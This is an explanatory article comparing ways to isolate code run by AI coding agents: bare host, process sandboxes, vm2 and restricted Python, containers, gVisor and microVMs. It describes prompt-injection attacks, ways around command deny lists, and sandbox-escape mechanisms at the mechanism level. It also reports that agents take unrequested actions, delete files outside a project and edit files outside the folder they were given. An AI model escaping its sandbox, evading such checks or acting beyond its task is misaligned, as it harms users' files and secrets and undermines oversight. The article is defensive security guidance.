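# Isolating code written by AI coding agents: containers, gVisor, microVMs and WebAssembly compared

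## What stands between agent-written code and the computer

A coding agent is an AI model in a program that lets it edit files and run commands. Developers give agents tasks such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The agent writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, often many times before a person reads any of the code. Isolation, or sandboxing, puts a boundary around that code to limit the damage a mistake or an attack inside can do outside. The boundary can be a library inside a programming language, a feature of the operating system or a whole virtual machine. These differ greatly in what has to fail before the code can escape.

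### How a model's command comes to run

A language model only produces text, so some other program has to run its commands. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for developers connecting its Claude models to a command line, describes the usual exchange. The developer's application sends Claude a task and tells it that a command line is available. Claude replies with a block of data that specifies a command. The application runs the command in a shell it has started and sends back the output and any error messages. Claude then specifies another command or finishes with an answer. The shell stays open throughout, so later commands can use files that earlier ones created.

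On a laptop, a company's build server or a rented computer in a data center, the operating system applies the permissions of the account that started the shell, whether a person or a model wrote the command. An agent that a developer starts from her own terminal can therefore read, change and delete whatever she can. Reading alone is a risk because the output goes back to the model. If a command prints a password and the model runs on its maker's servers, the password has left the machine. Anthropic advises developers to remove secrets from the output before it goes to the model.

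Checking each command before it runs is a weak defense. The same documentation includes a sample filter that permits nine commands and rejects the symbols that chain commands together, but only when those symbols stand as separate words, so they can pass if the spaces are left out. One of the nine commands prints the contents of a file, and the filter does not check file names, so the agent can use it to print a private key. A stricter list helps little once the agent may run programs it has written, because the filter cannot tell from a program's name what the program does. Anthropic describes the filter as a tripwire for obvious mistakes and isolation as "the real control".

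An intruder normally has to find a way to run code on a machine before doing anything else. A coding agent has that ability by design, as Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. The boundary around the agent therefore has to keep its code from getting out, whether a harmful command is a mistake or follows instructions that someone hid in a web page for the model to read.

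### The basic terms

The host is the computer and operating system outside the boundary. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, memory, devices and the network. A process, or running program, can't access the disk directly, so to open a file it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* defines the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. Linux has about 350 system calls, including ones for reading a file, starting another process and making a network connection.

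Before opening a file for a process, the kernel compares the process's user and group with the file's permissions. Processes run by root, the administrator account, bypass these checks. Linux divides root's authority into separate powers, called Linux capabilities, so that an administrator can grant a process only some of them. The Linux manual page *capabilities(7)* lists 41. One overrides file permissions. Another, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers so many operations that the manual page suggests the name "the new root".

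The kernel keeps copies of file contents in memory, called the page cache, to reduce disk access. Normal reads and writes go through this cache, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Cache*. Once the kernel has loaded a page for one process, others can reuse it, as O'Reilly's *The Page Cache* describes. A kernel flaw that lets one process alter a cached page can therefore change what other processes read from that file.

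A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something the whole machine normally shares. The Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types. The mount namespace matters most for files because it determines which folders a process can open. A user namespace lets a process be root inside a container and an ordinary user outside it. The Linux man-pages' *CGROUPS(7)* defines a cgroup, or control group, as a way to limit and monitor the memory, processor time and other resources that a group of processes uses. Cgroups stop a runaway program from exhausting the machine's resources, but they don't hide the machine's files from it.

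A container combines these features. It is a group of processes that runs on the host's kernel but has a restricted view of the host. The container runtime is the host program that creates and starts the container. Docker, the most familiar container software, uses the runc runtime by default and adds a seccomp filter, which blocks chosen system calls.

A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that handles system calls in place of the host's kernel. The main example is Google's gVisor, which handles them in a component called the Sentry.

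A virtual machine runs a complete second operating system, the guest, with its own kernel. It relies on two pieces of host software. The hypervisor uses processor features to run the guest and keep its memory separate from the host's. KVM is the hypervisor built into Linux. The virtual machine monitor is a host program, such as QEMU or Firecracker, that gives the guest its virtual disk, network card and other devices. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few virtual devices, built to start fast and expose little to attack. Engineers at Amazon Web Services developed Firecracker to run microVMs for the company's cloud customers (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, *Firecracker*, 2020).

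The attack surface of a boundary is all the code that an untrusted program can reach and try to break. An escape happens when code inside a boundary gains unauthorized access to something outside it. Marchand and colleagues count an agent as having escaped a container once it reads a file on the host that lies outside all the container's namespaces.

### One request in six arrangements

Agent-written code might try to read the user's SSH private key. SSH is the standard way to log in to remote servers, and many developers also use it to upload code. The key is a file, normally in the .ssh folder of the home directory. Anyone who copies it can log in wherever the key is valid, unless a passphrase protects it. The file's permissions usually let only the owner read it, but they don't stop a program that runs under the owner's account.

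- On the bare host, nothing has to fail. The account owns the file, so the kernel returns the contents.
- A sandbox inside a language runtime, for example a JavaScript or Python library that withholds the file functions from untrusted code, still runs in a process with the user's permissions. The library has to fail: if the code finds one way back to a withheld function, the kernel grants the request as it would on the bare host.
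- WebAssembly is a program format whose runtime confines each program to its own memory and provides no system calls, only the functions that the developer supplies. The request succeeds if one of those functions opens files in the home directory, or if the runtime itself has a flaw.
- In a container, the mount namespace leaves out the .ssh folder. The request succeeds if somebody has mounted the home directory or granted the container excessive powers, or if the host kernel or the container runtime has a flaw that the code can use.
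- Under gVisor, the Sentry handles the request and exposes only the folders in the configuration. If the key is in none of them, the code must break both the Sentry and the host kernel, which, gVisor's developers write, have no code in common.
- In a microVM, the guest kernel searches the guest's own disk, which holds no key. The request succeeds if somebody has shared a folder that contains it, or if the virtual machine monitor, the hypervisor or the processor's virtualization features have a usable flaw.

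From WebAssembly onward, one careless setting can expose the key even if no software fails. Choosing a stronger technology does not remove that risk, so a comparison has to cover the configuration as well as the mechanism, and three questions cover both.

### What does the boundary share with the host?

A fault in any component that agent-written code shares with the host can affect both. Containers share the host's kernel, including its network code, file caches and memory management. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), a shayon.dev blog post comparing these techniques, points out that a flaw in how the kernel reads a malformed network packet therefore affects every container on the machine. The post describes namespaces as "visibility walls", not security boundaries. That is a little harsh, since code in a container can't reach files outside its mount namespace as long as the kernel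 works correctly. But that code can also attack the kernel that enforces this restriction.

Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, order the options by how much of the operating system's work the host kernel still does, from most to least: ordinary Linux processes, containers, gVisor, Firecracker and full virtual machines under QEMU. This order doesn't rank them by safety. A full virtual machine leaves little to the host kernel, but QEMU is a large program with many features, and a flaw in it can matter as much as one in the kernel.

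The page cache follows the same pattern. A container uses the host's cache, a guest kernel keeps its own, and gVisor is in between. According to gVisor's *Resource Model*, gVisor can map host files directly into a sandbox, so several sandboxes may share the same host memory.

All six arrangements share the processor. Ordinary, sandboxed and virtualized code can all carry out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as the timing of the processor's work. gVisor's *Security Model* leaves defense against these attacks to the host's kernel and hardware. On a Mac, Docker runs all its containers inside a single Linux virtual machine, according to shayon.dev, so they share that machine's kernel rather than the Mac's.

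Coding agents commonly run code on a shared kernel. Marchand and colleagues report that companies serving models at very large scale typically use microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software and many tools on developers' own machines use standard Docker containers for speed and compatibility.

### How large is the interface the code can attack?

The number of permitted system calls is a first measure of isolation. In 2020, Anjali and colleagues found that Docker's default filter allowed all but 44 of Linux's roughly 350 calls. gVisor's Sentry could make 53 different calls to the host, or 68 when it used the host's network directly, and Firecracker could make 36. All three have changed since, so the exact figures are dated.

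The counts also describe different stages of an attack. Code in a container makes its 300 or so permitted calls directly to the host's kernel. Code under gVisor makes its calls to the Sentry, which supported 237 of them at the time, and only an attacker who has taken over the Sentry can use the 53. In a microVM, the code deals first with the guest kernel, then with the hypervisor and a few virtual devices. According to AWS, Firecracker has no graphics, no direct access to physical hardware and almost none of a PC's older devices. An attacker who has taken control of the Firecracker process is left with the 36 calls.

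A small number of system calls can still trigger a lot of kernel code. Anjali and colleagues ran processor, network, memory and file-writing workloads for ten minutes each and recorded which lines of the host kernel's code ran at least once.

| Platform | Host kernel lines executed, of 806,318 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux | 63,163 |
| Firecracker | 77,392 |
| Containers | 90,595 |
| gVisor | 91,161 |

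Each form of isolation caused more kernel code to run than no isolation. gVisor still exposes less than a container does, because hostile code has far less control over a system call that the Sentry makes on its behalf than over one it makes itself. The test workloads were well behaved, so the measurements don't reflect this difference. Both gVisor and Firecracker still rely on the host kernel as part of the defense, so it needs to be kept up to date.

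Even with virtualization hardware, a virtual machine's attack surface depends on which devices the host imitates for it. gVisor's developers argue that the host kernel's code for imitating devices can be more complex than a simple system call and carries the same risks. They have a competing product to defend, but their point is sound. WebAssembly code can call only the functions the developer supplies, so its attack surface consists of those functions and any flaws in the runtime. The attack surface of a language sandbox is harder to measure, because any object the code can reach may lead back to a withheld function.

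### What is passed through on purpose?

An agent needs the project's files, usually a way to download packages, and sometimes a credential for the server that stores the code. The operator has to grant access to each. A container gets the files through a mounted folder, and a virtual machine through a shared folder, often using virtio-fs. No boundary prevents code from using what its operator has given it. gVisor's developers say that an attacker inside the sandbox keeps access to everything the configuration allows. If the operator shares the home directory, code in a microVM can read the SSH key as easily as code running directly on the host. This is not an escape by the definition above, because the operator granted the access.

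Some connections between a container and its host give the code inside much more access than they appear to. One is the Docker socket, the local connection through which programs control Docker's background service, which usually runs as root. If a developer passes the socket into a container so that the agent can build other containers, the agent's code can also use that service to control the whole host.

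Network access is the other large gap in isolation. Code that cannot escape its sandbox can still send out every secret it can read, according to shayon.dev, and it can attack any vulnerable service on the host that accepts its connections. A forgotten password file in a project folder is a modest risk on a machine with no route to the internet, but with an unrestricted connection the code can send the password out in seconds, even when the kernel, the Sentry or the hypervisor is working as designed.

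The answer to the third question differs for every installation. The first depends mainly on the technology, and the table below shows the answer for each one, assuming nobody has granted any extra access.

| Arrangement | What the code shares with the host |
|---|---|
| Bare host | The kernel, the page cache and everything the user's account can reach |
| Sandbox inside a language runtime | The kernel, the page cache, and a process that holds the user's permissions |
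| WebAssembly | The runtime's process, though the code can use only its own memory and the supplied functions |
| Container | The kernel and the page cache, with a separate view of files, processes and network |
| gVisor | The host kernel, indirectly through the Sentry and its helper process; memory that holds any host files mapped in |
| microVM | The hypervisor, which is part of the host kernel, and the virtual machine monitor; the guest has its own kernel and page cache |

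## Whether to run the agent on the bare host

Running a coding agent on the bare host takes no preparation. The agent has the developer's compilers, settings and logins from the first minute, and all the developer's access along with them. An agent running as the logged-in user can reach:

- every file the user can open, including other projects, personal documents and any external or network drive connected at the time
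- secrets such as SSH keys and the API tokens in .env files, both of which NVIDIA names as targets for theft on developers' machines
- command-line tools that are already logged in, which can publish code or change servers in the cloud
- the internet, the local network and services on the machine itself, such as a test database that asks for no password
- files that other programs run later, such as shell startup files and Git hooks, the scripts that Git runs at set moments
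- the Docker socket, if the user's account can use Docker.

The agent normally needs an administrator's password to alter the operating system, but not to alter the files a developer would miss most, because those belong to the user's own account.

### Accidental deletion

An agent with this access can do damage even if nobody attacks it. Docker, which offers its own sandbox for agents, says in *Coding Agent Horror Stories* that an agent asked to "clean up" a project, for example, can end up deleting files far outside it. A single wrong path in the command can cause this, and files deleted from the command line normally bypass the trash.

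The evidence on how often agents overstep is indirect. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) summarizes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. The reviewers found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted file access and constantly approving its actions. Rashidi also cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic instructions. Neither figure measures how often users lose files, because most unrequested actions delete nothing and nobody counts the sessions that end without trouble.

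*Cursor IDE agent made changes outside of the open directory*, a user's report on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, describes a milder accident in which the agent changed files outside the folder the user had opened. The reply suggested turning on the editor's sandbox. It also said that Cursor blocks the agent's file tools from accessing .env files by default, but that the model can still print them with a terminal command.

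### How many developers isolate their agents

There is no representative figure for how many people isolate their coding agents. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people online while designing a sandbox for Macs. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38%) currently isolated them, 7 had stopped and 35 had never done so. Prasakis recruited people through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in security, so he expects the true share to be lower. But 7 of the 35 who had never isolated their agents said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, so not all of the 35 were running agents on the bare host.

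Two larger datasets cover permissions rather than isolation. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. Sixty percent blocked agents from making unapproved system changes, and 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 settings files that developers had published on GitHub for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of these, 22.2% let the agent run the deletion command rm without asking, and 14.5% let it run any Python program, which can also delete files. Developers don't usually publish these files, so the sample is unusual, and a settings file doesn't show whether the agent ran inside a container.

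### Why many accept the risk

Of the 35 people in Prasakis's survey who had never isolated an agent, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good options, and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. Respondents could choose several answers. For this group, a product's default setting probably matters more than how well its sandbox works.

Among the 33 current and former users of isolation, 8 complained of having to set everything up from scratch, 8 of trouble with networking and 7 of hard or slow file sharing. Six of the 7 who had stopped using it said the security benefit was not worth the effort. But 9 of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

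A new container or virtual machine takes work to set up because it has none of the developer's tools, settings or logins. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the setup effort as minimal to low for a process sandbox, medium for a ready-made development container and high for a virtual machine.

Some tools can't be moved off the host. A Linux virtual machine on a Mac is unsuitable for testing a native Mac app, as Prasakis notes of his own product. Graphics processors (GPUs) are also awkward to use from a virtual machine. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes normally isolating agents in a virtual machine but using containers for work that needs a GPU, because passing the GPU through causes too much friction. That is a reason to accept a container's weaker boundary, but not to run the agent on the bare host.

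Agents that build or test containers need Docker. Giving them the host's Docker socket would undo the isolation, so they need a separate Docker service. Docker Sandboxes, a free product that runs agents in microVMs, includes one.

On a Mac, a Linux container or microVM runs on a guest kernel, so file access in a shared project folder has to cross between the guest and macOS. This can slow down projects with thousands of small files and break tools that watch for changes. Prasakis tested five microVM sandboxes on Macs, including his own, and found that an edit made on the Mac did not trigger a change notification inside any of them. A development server that relies on those notifications will keep running the old code.

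A lack of bad experiences is probably another reason people run agents on the bare host, but the surveys don't establish it. Nine of Prasakis's 35 respondents said the benefit of isolation did not seem worth the effort for their use. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share who strongly agreed that security was a barrier to using agents fell from 56% in 2025 to 44% in April 2026. Months of trouble-free use could explain both results, but so could better models or habit.

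Experienced developers disagree too. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) compares the published accounts of four well-known practitioners. Simon Willison considers a sandbox the only credible solution and has not seen documentation that convinces him to trust the sandboxes built into agents. Peter Steinberger gives his agent access to his whole projects folder and describes no further boundaries.

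### What approval prompts add

Developers who run agents on the bare host often rely on approving each risky command. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before writing files, running shell commands or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands an agent proposes are harmless.

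Experienced users approved commands automatically about twice as often as new users, and they interrupted the agent more often. Watching the agent can work when it drifts slowly off course, but does little against a deletion that finishes in under a second.

Prompts also can't stop anything that runs before the first one appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of such flaws. In the simplest, an attacker put a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically, into a project's settings file. Claude Code read that file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so opening the project ran the attacker's command. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user has agreed to trust the folder.

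Lists of forbidden commands are no substitute for isolation. Only 1.1% of the files UpGuard collected contained any deny rule, and such rules are easy to get around. According to Rashidi, researchers tested 1,709 published lists by having a language model suggest ways around them and then running its suggestions. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the kind of bypass.

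Anthropic responded to prompt fatigue by adding a process sandbox where most commands run without a permission prompt. The number of prompts fell by 84%, but that figure doesn't directly measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

### The lightest step up: a process sandbox

A process sandbox is an operating-system restriction on a single command and every process it starts. It needs no container image or guest operating system. The command uses the tools already installed on the host but has fewer rights than the user.

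On a Mac, agents usually restrict commands with Seatbelt, which is part of macOS. The kernel checks each command's actions against a policy that specifies, for example, where the command may write. On Linux, agents commonly use bubblewrap, a small program that starts the command in new namespaces with its own view of the file system. Bubblewrap needs permission to create user namespaces, which recent versions of Ubuntu restrict by default.

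Claude Code's sandbox illustrates what such a policy covers. Anthropic's documentation gives these defaults:

- **Writing:** a command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. Even there, it can't change Git hooks, shell startup files or Claude Code's own settings, because another program might later run whatever it had put in them with full rights.
- **Reading:** a command can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks them.
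- **Network:** a command has no direct connection. It has to go through a proxy on the host, which checks the name of each site against a list of allowed ones. The list starts empty.

These limits would stop a sandboxed command from wiping the home directory, but not from deleting the project, including uncommitted work, so it makes sense to push the work to a remote server before a long run. The system in *Steerability via constraints* goes further by giving the agent a copy to work on and read-only access to the original repository. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, has a folder setting that allows reading and writing but not deletion, though the agent could presumably still ruin a file by overwriting it.

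A command run under Seatbelt still shares the host's kernel, as a container does, so a kernel flaw may let it escape. Prasakis leaves open whether Seatbelt is weaker than a microVM in practice, because the answer depends on the threat. A correct write policy is enough to stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder, but someone who expects hostile code to attack the kernel needs stronger isolation.

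The larger gaps arise because Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's own file tools follow separate permission rules. Hooks run with the user's full access, as do local MCP servers, which are helper programs that connect the model to other tools and data. Anthropic therefore considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for unattended work. It offers a separate program, the sandbox runtime, that puts all of Claude Code inside the same kind of boundary.

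Exceptions weaken the sandbox further. Docker doesn't work inside it, most database clients can't connect from it, and Git can't connect over SSH from it on a Mac. A user can exempt such commands, but they then run with full access. If an exempt command takes instructions from a file in the project, the agent can rewrite that file and then run the command. Claude Code may also offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and in the mode that skips permission prompts it reruns the command without asking. One setting turns off these retries. Another prevents Claude Code from starting if the sandbox is unavailable; by default, it runs without one.

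Attackers can target the agent program itself. Rashidi reports that contestants at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules required attacks to work through ordinary use of the agent, without its unsafe modes. The successful attack on Codex exploited a flaw in how the program handled input.

### Which agents turn it on

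Several agents now sandbox commands by default. *Sandbox*, in OpenAI's Codex documentation, describes a default mode in which commands can edit files only in the workspace. OpenAI built a separate sandbox for Windows because Windows had no equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Cursor's *Terminal* describes a similar default, and so does Zed, another code editor. WSL2 in the table is Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

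| Agent | Process sandbox for shell commands | On Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | On by default | Its own sandbox, or the Linux one inside WSL2 |
| Cursor | On by default | Inside WSL2 |
| Zed's agent panel | On by default | Through WSL only |
| Claude Code | Off until someone turns it on | Inside WSL2 only |

GitHub Copilot has a sandbox too. In Visual Studio Code, one chat command makes Copilot approve every action automatically, and GitHub (2026) suggests combining it with terminal sandboxing. Since September 2026, companies have been able to set sandbox rules centrally for Copilot in JetBrains editors, and these rules override a developer's own settings.

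Codex users can change the default by switching to "full access", which removes the file and network limits and the approval prompts. Anyone relying on a sandbox should therefore check the current session's mode as well as the product's documentation.

### When the bare host is enough

The bare host is a reasonable choice when the machine holds nothing worth protecting, such as a spare computer or a rented server that the developer erases after each task. In Prasakis's survey, 2 of the 26 people who isolated their agents used a separate machine for AI. On such a machine, another layer of isolation might protect only files that the developer can replace in minutes.

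Running the agent directly on a spare machine works only if the machine holds nothing valuable and can't reach anything valuable. A spare laptop signed in to the developer's email and cloud accounts is not disposable, and neither is one that can reach unprotected servers on an office network. The agent also needs a login for its model, and often one for the code repository. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, argue that a microVM holding cloud credentials is not meaningfully safer than a container holding the same ones. By the same reasoning, a spare laptop holding those credentials is not meaningfully safer either.

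A repository with no secrets is a weaker reason to use the bare host, because the agent can reach everything in the user account, including SSH keys and family photos stored outside the project. If the account also contains nothing private, or the developer reads every command and can restore everything from a backup, running without isolation may be reasonable for short, supervised tasks. Even then, a process sandbox adds so little overhead that it is worth turning on if the computer is in everyday use. For sessions that skip permission prompts, Anthropic advises always using a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime.

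## Sandboxes inside a language runtime: vm2 and restricted Python

An application may need only a few lines of model-written code at a time, for example a function that sorts a table. The quickest way to run them is inside the application's own process, after removing the functions that open files, start programs or use the network. The code starts almost immediately, works directly on the application's data and needs no container. The best-known JavaScript library for this is vm2. In 2023, more than 200,000 GitHub projects depended on it, according to Semgrep's *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript*.

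The kernel still gives this code all the application's permissions, so the missing functions are its only restraint.

### Why removing functions fails

Trusted and untrusted code in the same process share one set of objects. When a sandbox hides a function's name from the untrusted code, the function stays in memory because the application still needs it, and other objects still refer to it. An attacker can reach the function through any path that the sandbox's author fails to block.

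Every Python value has an attribute that points to its class. Each class points to the class it inherits from, and the chain ends at a class named `object`, which can list the classes derived directly from it. Some of those classes usually come from modules that have already loaded file or operating-system functions, and their methods link to everything in their module. Code can therefore start from an empty string and follow these links to a function that runs commands, without importing anything.

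In JavaScript, most objects link to their constructor, the function that creates objects of their kind. The constructor's own constructor is Function, which turns text into working code. This is harmless while every object belongs to the sandbox, because code made by the sandbox's Function can access only the sandbox's variables. But if untrusted code passes a bad argument to one of the application's functions, the resulting error object may be created outside the sandbox. If the code catches that error, it can follow the same links to the application's Function. It can then use that Function to reach the process object of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and start any program on the host.

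The Node.js module vm gives code its own set of global variables. Its documentation, *VM (executing JavaScript)*, warns that the module "is not a security mechanism. Do not use it to run untrusted code." Some tutorials are less clear, such as W3Schools' *Node.js VM Module*, which lists "Running untrusted code safely in a sandbox" among the module's uses, then cautions that the module isn't completely secure.

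### vm2's escapes, end and return

Patrik Simek started vm2 in 2014 to address that weakness. It surrounds the vm module with proxies, stand-in objects that intercept every exchange between the sandbox and the application. If an object passes between them without a proxy, that can be enough for code to escape the sandbox.

In spring 2023, Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA) issued three alerts about vm2 in under six weeks. *Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Library* (2023) covered CVE-2023-29017 (a CVE number publicly identifies a known vulnerability). *Critical Vulnerabilities in vm2 Library* (2023) added CVE-2023-29199 and CVE-2023-30547, and *Critical Vulnerability in vm2 Sandbox Library* (2023) added CVE-2023-32314. All four vulnerabilities scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and each release that fixed one still contained the next.

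On May 23, SeungHyun Lee of KAIST Hacking Lab in South Korea reported an escape that the maintainers could not fix. One maintainer wrote in vm2's discussion thread *Discontinued* that a fix would require changing the whole sandboxing strategy. Simek blamed the growing complexity of Node.js and recommended another library, isolated-vm. According to *Warning* by the CCB, Belgium's cybersecurity center, the project ended on July 11 with two escapes unpatched, CVE-2023-37466 and CVE-2023-37903.

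Many projects kept using vm2. HackingPassion, a security blog, puts downloads after the announcement at around a million a week and says the project returned in October 2025 with version 3.10.0. A new escape had appeared by January 2026, and version 3.10.2 fixed it, according to Heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*. More escapes followed in May.

In both periods, the cause is that an object from the application reaches the sandboxed code. The examples below come from GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* and *CVE-2026-26956* (2026), GCVE's *CVE-2026-43997* (2026), and vm2's own advisories.

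| Alert or advisory | Escape | What reached the sandboxed code |
|---|---|---|
| April 10, 2023 | CVE-2023-29017 | Application objects passed to the function that formats error reports |
| April 20, 2023 | CVE-2023-30547 | An error from the application that vm2 had not filtered |
| May 19, 2023 | CVE-2023-32314 | An application object created unexpectedly by a proxy |
| January 2026 | CVE-2026-22709 | An unfiltered error from an asynchronous function |
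| May 5, 2026 | CVE-2026-26956 | The process object itself, on Node.js 25 only |
| May 13, 2026 | CVE-2026-43997 | The application's Object constructor |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-47210 | A type error created outside the sandbox, on Node.js 26 |

vm2's handling of JavaScript errors shows why patching hasn't ended the escapes. OSV's *CVE-2026-26332* (2026) describes an escape through SuppressedError, an error type that can contain other errors. A later advisory reported that vm2 filtered those inner errors but ignored an error's "cause" field, which can also hold an application object. The maintainers fixed that, and researchers then found two ways around the fix. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, compares the patching to whack-a-mole in *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2*.

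Changes to Node.js also create new ways to escape the sandbox. Several of the 2026 escapes work only on Node.js 26. One of them works because that version's JavaScript engine changed how it handles promises, which are objects that represent results not yet available. A developer can therefore introduce a vulnerability by updating Node.js without changing vm2.

Other failures began with modules that the application had allowed. NodeVM, the more permissive of vm2's two sandboxes, can give code access to chosen Node.js modules, but their functions still run with the application's privileges. According to GitLab's list, allowing the cryptography module let code load a native library from disk into the application, and allowing the HTTPS module exposed the application's web credentials. Blocking modules by name could also fail. One configuration blocked the file module, "fs", but not "fs/promises",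 which can also write files. CVE-2026-47140 arose because vm2's own blocklist omitted two modules that could run code on the host. It was one of four flaws rated 10 out of 10 that version 3.11.4 fixed in May, as Heise's *Node.js* reported. On September 27, OffSeq's *vm2 before 3.12.2 contains an authorization bypass in the NodeVM external-module resolver* (2026) listed another module-loading flaw, CVE-2026-100721.

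GitLab lists 45 vm2 advisories for 2026, compared with four for 2023. Some of the 45 concern only crashes or leaked data, and the list omits some escapes from both years. Closer scrutiny may explain part of the increase, but this is still a poor record for a sandbox that has to contain code nobody has read.

In vm2's documentation, the maintainers say they expect more sandbox bypasses and strongly recommend stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources. They consider vm2 suitable for code from relatively trusted sources, such as plugins by vetted authors, when it is used with other layers of protection. A coding agent that reads web pages and strangers' bug reports is not a relatively trusted source.

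The documentation's first alternative, isolated-vm, gives the code a separate heap, the memory in which a JavaScript engine keeps its objects. The code then shares no objects with the host program, at least until the developer passes something in. But isolated-vm is in maintenance mode, and its users have to update the engine themselves.

### Restricted Python

Python once had a restricted mode. The rexec module ran code with a reduced set of built-in functions, and Bastion wrapped an object so that code could use only some of its methods. Python's developers disabled both in version 2.3, released in 2003, because of security holes they could not readily fix, and Python 3 removed them.

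Victor Stinner, one of Python's core developers, tried again with pysandbox in 2010. It worked mostly by blocking dangerous features, so any it missed would be a vulnerability, as Stinner (2012) acknowledged in *Add a frozendict builtin type*. The first escape came three months after release. Code could alter the table of built-in functions and so change the sandbox's own protections. Stinner blocked the operations the escape used, but someone found another way to alter the same table.

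In autumn 2013 a security challenge exposed two more vulnerabilities in less than a day. One used the function that compiles Python code. When a file isn't valid Python, the error message includes the offending line, so an attacker could read any file on the disk line by line. The other used an error's traceback, the record of which functions were running when the error occurred. The traceback links to those functions' variables, and the code followed these links out of the sandbox into the trusted part of the program.

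Stinner fixed both, then gave up the project. In *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013), he took the compiler flaw as proof that a sandbox inside the standard Python interpreter can't work, because unrelated functions can give indirect access to files. An audit would have to cover the interpreter itself, where two directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C. The protections also made the sandbox useless for real programs, since they forbade even deleting an entry from a dictionary. He advised putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox.

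RestrictedPython, a library that came out of the Zope web framework, rewrites code before running it so that guard functions check each access to an attribute. Its documentation says it is not a sandbox system. The library has lasted much longer than pysandbox, but CVE-2023-37271 let code reach the variables of running functions through generators, a route much like the traceback attack of ten years earlier. CVE-2025-22153 depended on a bug in how Python runs a newer form of error handling, and RestrictedPython's maintainers responded by forbidding that form.

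### The same mistake in AI tools

smolagents, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, builds agents that act by writing Python. By default the code runs in the developer's own environment, though not in the ordinary interpreter. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* describes a replacement that imports only listed modules, limits the number of operations and refuses any operation its authors haven't defined. This is stricter than deleting functions from normal Python, but the code still handles real Python objects.

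The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published the first escape, *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), on July 27, 2025. Code could get out through modules on the allowed list. Smolagents 1.17.0 fixed the flaw. On September 3, JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) disclosed CVE-2025-9959. The interpreter checked some, but not all, of the special attributes that link Python objects to their classes and internals. Versions before 1.21.0 are vulnerable. A third flaw, CVE-2026-4963, lets an attacker run code through the parts of the interpreter that handle function calls and two other kinds of statement. Positive Technologies' *Hugging Face · Smolagents · CVE-2026-4963* reports no known fixed version.

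Hugging Face had argued that damage was unlikely if developers chose the model themselves. JFrog's attack doesn't need a malicious model because it uses prompt injection. An attacker puts instructions into text the agent reads, and the model can follow them. Hugging Face's later documentation, *Python code executors*, describes the choice of where the code runs as critical for security.

n8n, a tool for automating workflows that often include AI models, lets users write JavaScript expressions in the fields of a workflow. CVE-2025-68613, disclosed in December 2025, let a logged-in user write an expression that reached the process object and ran commands on the server. Researchers disclosed another expression escape, CVE-2026-1470, a month later. (n8n's Python feature had a separate escape, from Pyodide.)

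### When a small interpreter is defensible

An interpreter built for one narrow job, such as evaluating a pricing formula or a search filter, is still an option. Stinner thought his pysandbox was practical only for expressions like "1+(2*3)", and an interpreter for those can be short enough to read in an afternoon.

A small interpreter isn't necessarily a safe sandbox. By default, code running in SCI, an interpreter for Clojure, can't read or write files. But on Node.js, SCI's function for reading an array can also read any property of any JavaScript value. Borkent, who wrote SCI, demonstrates in *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe* that code can get JavaScript's Function constructor from a one-letter string by reading the string's constructor and then that constructor's constructor. Borkent now advises against relying on SCI as a sandbox on JavaScript hosts.

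So an interpreter is defensible when:

- the program can't look up attributes or properties by name, except from a short fixed list
- values that cross the boundary are copies of plain data such as numbers, text and lists, never live objects from the application
- every function the program can call does one harmless thing and accepts no file paths, network addresses or code
- the interpreter itself stops programs that run too long or use too much memory
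- one person can review all of the code that handles the untrusted program.

The last condition is easy to misjudge. In a 2016 discussion of another restricted Python, which he also broke, Stinner pointed out that access to Python's text type alone exposes about 20,000 lines of C (figure quoted in D'Aprano, 2016, *Challenge*).

A coding agent can't work within these limits because it has to install packages, run compilers and start test suites. A small interpreter can protect one feature of an application, but it can't replace an isolation boundary around an agent.

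### How to recognize one in a product

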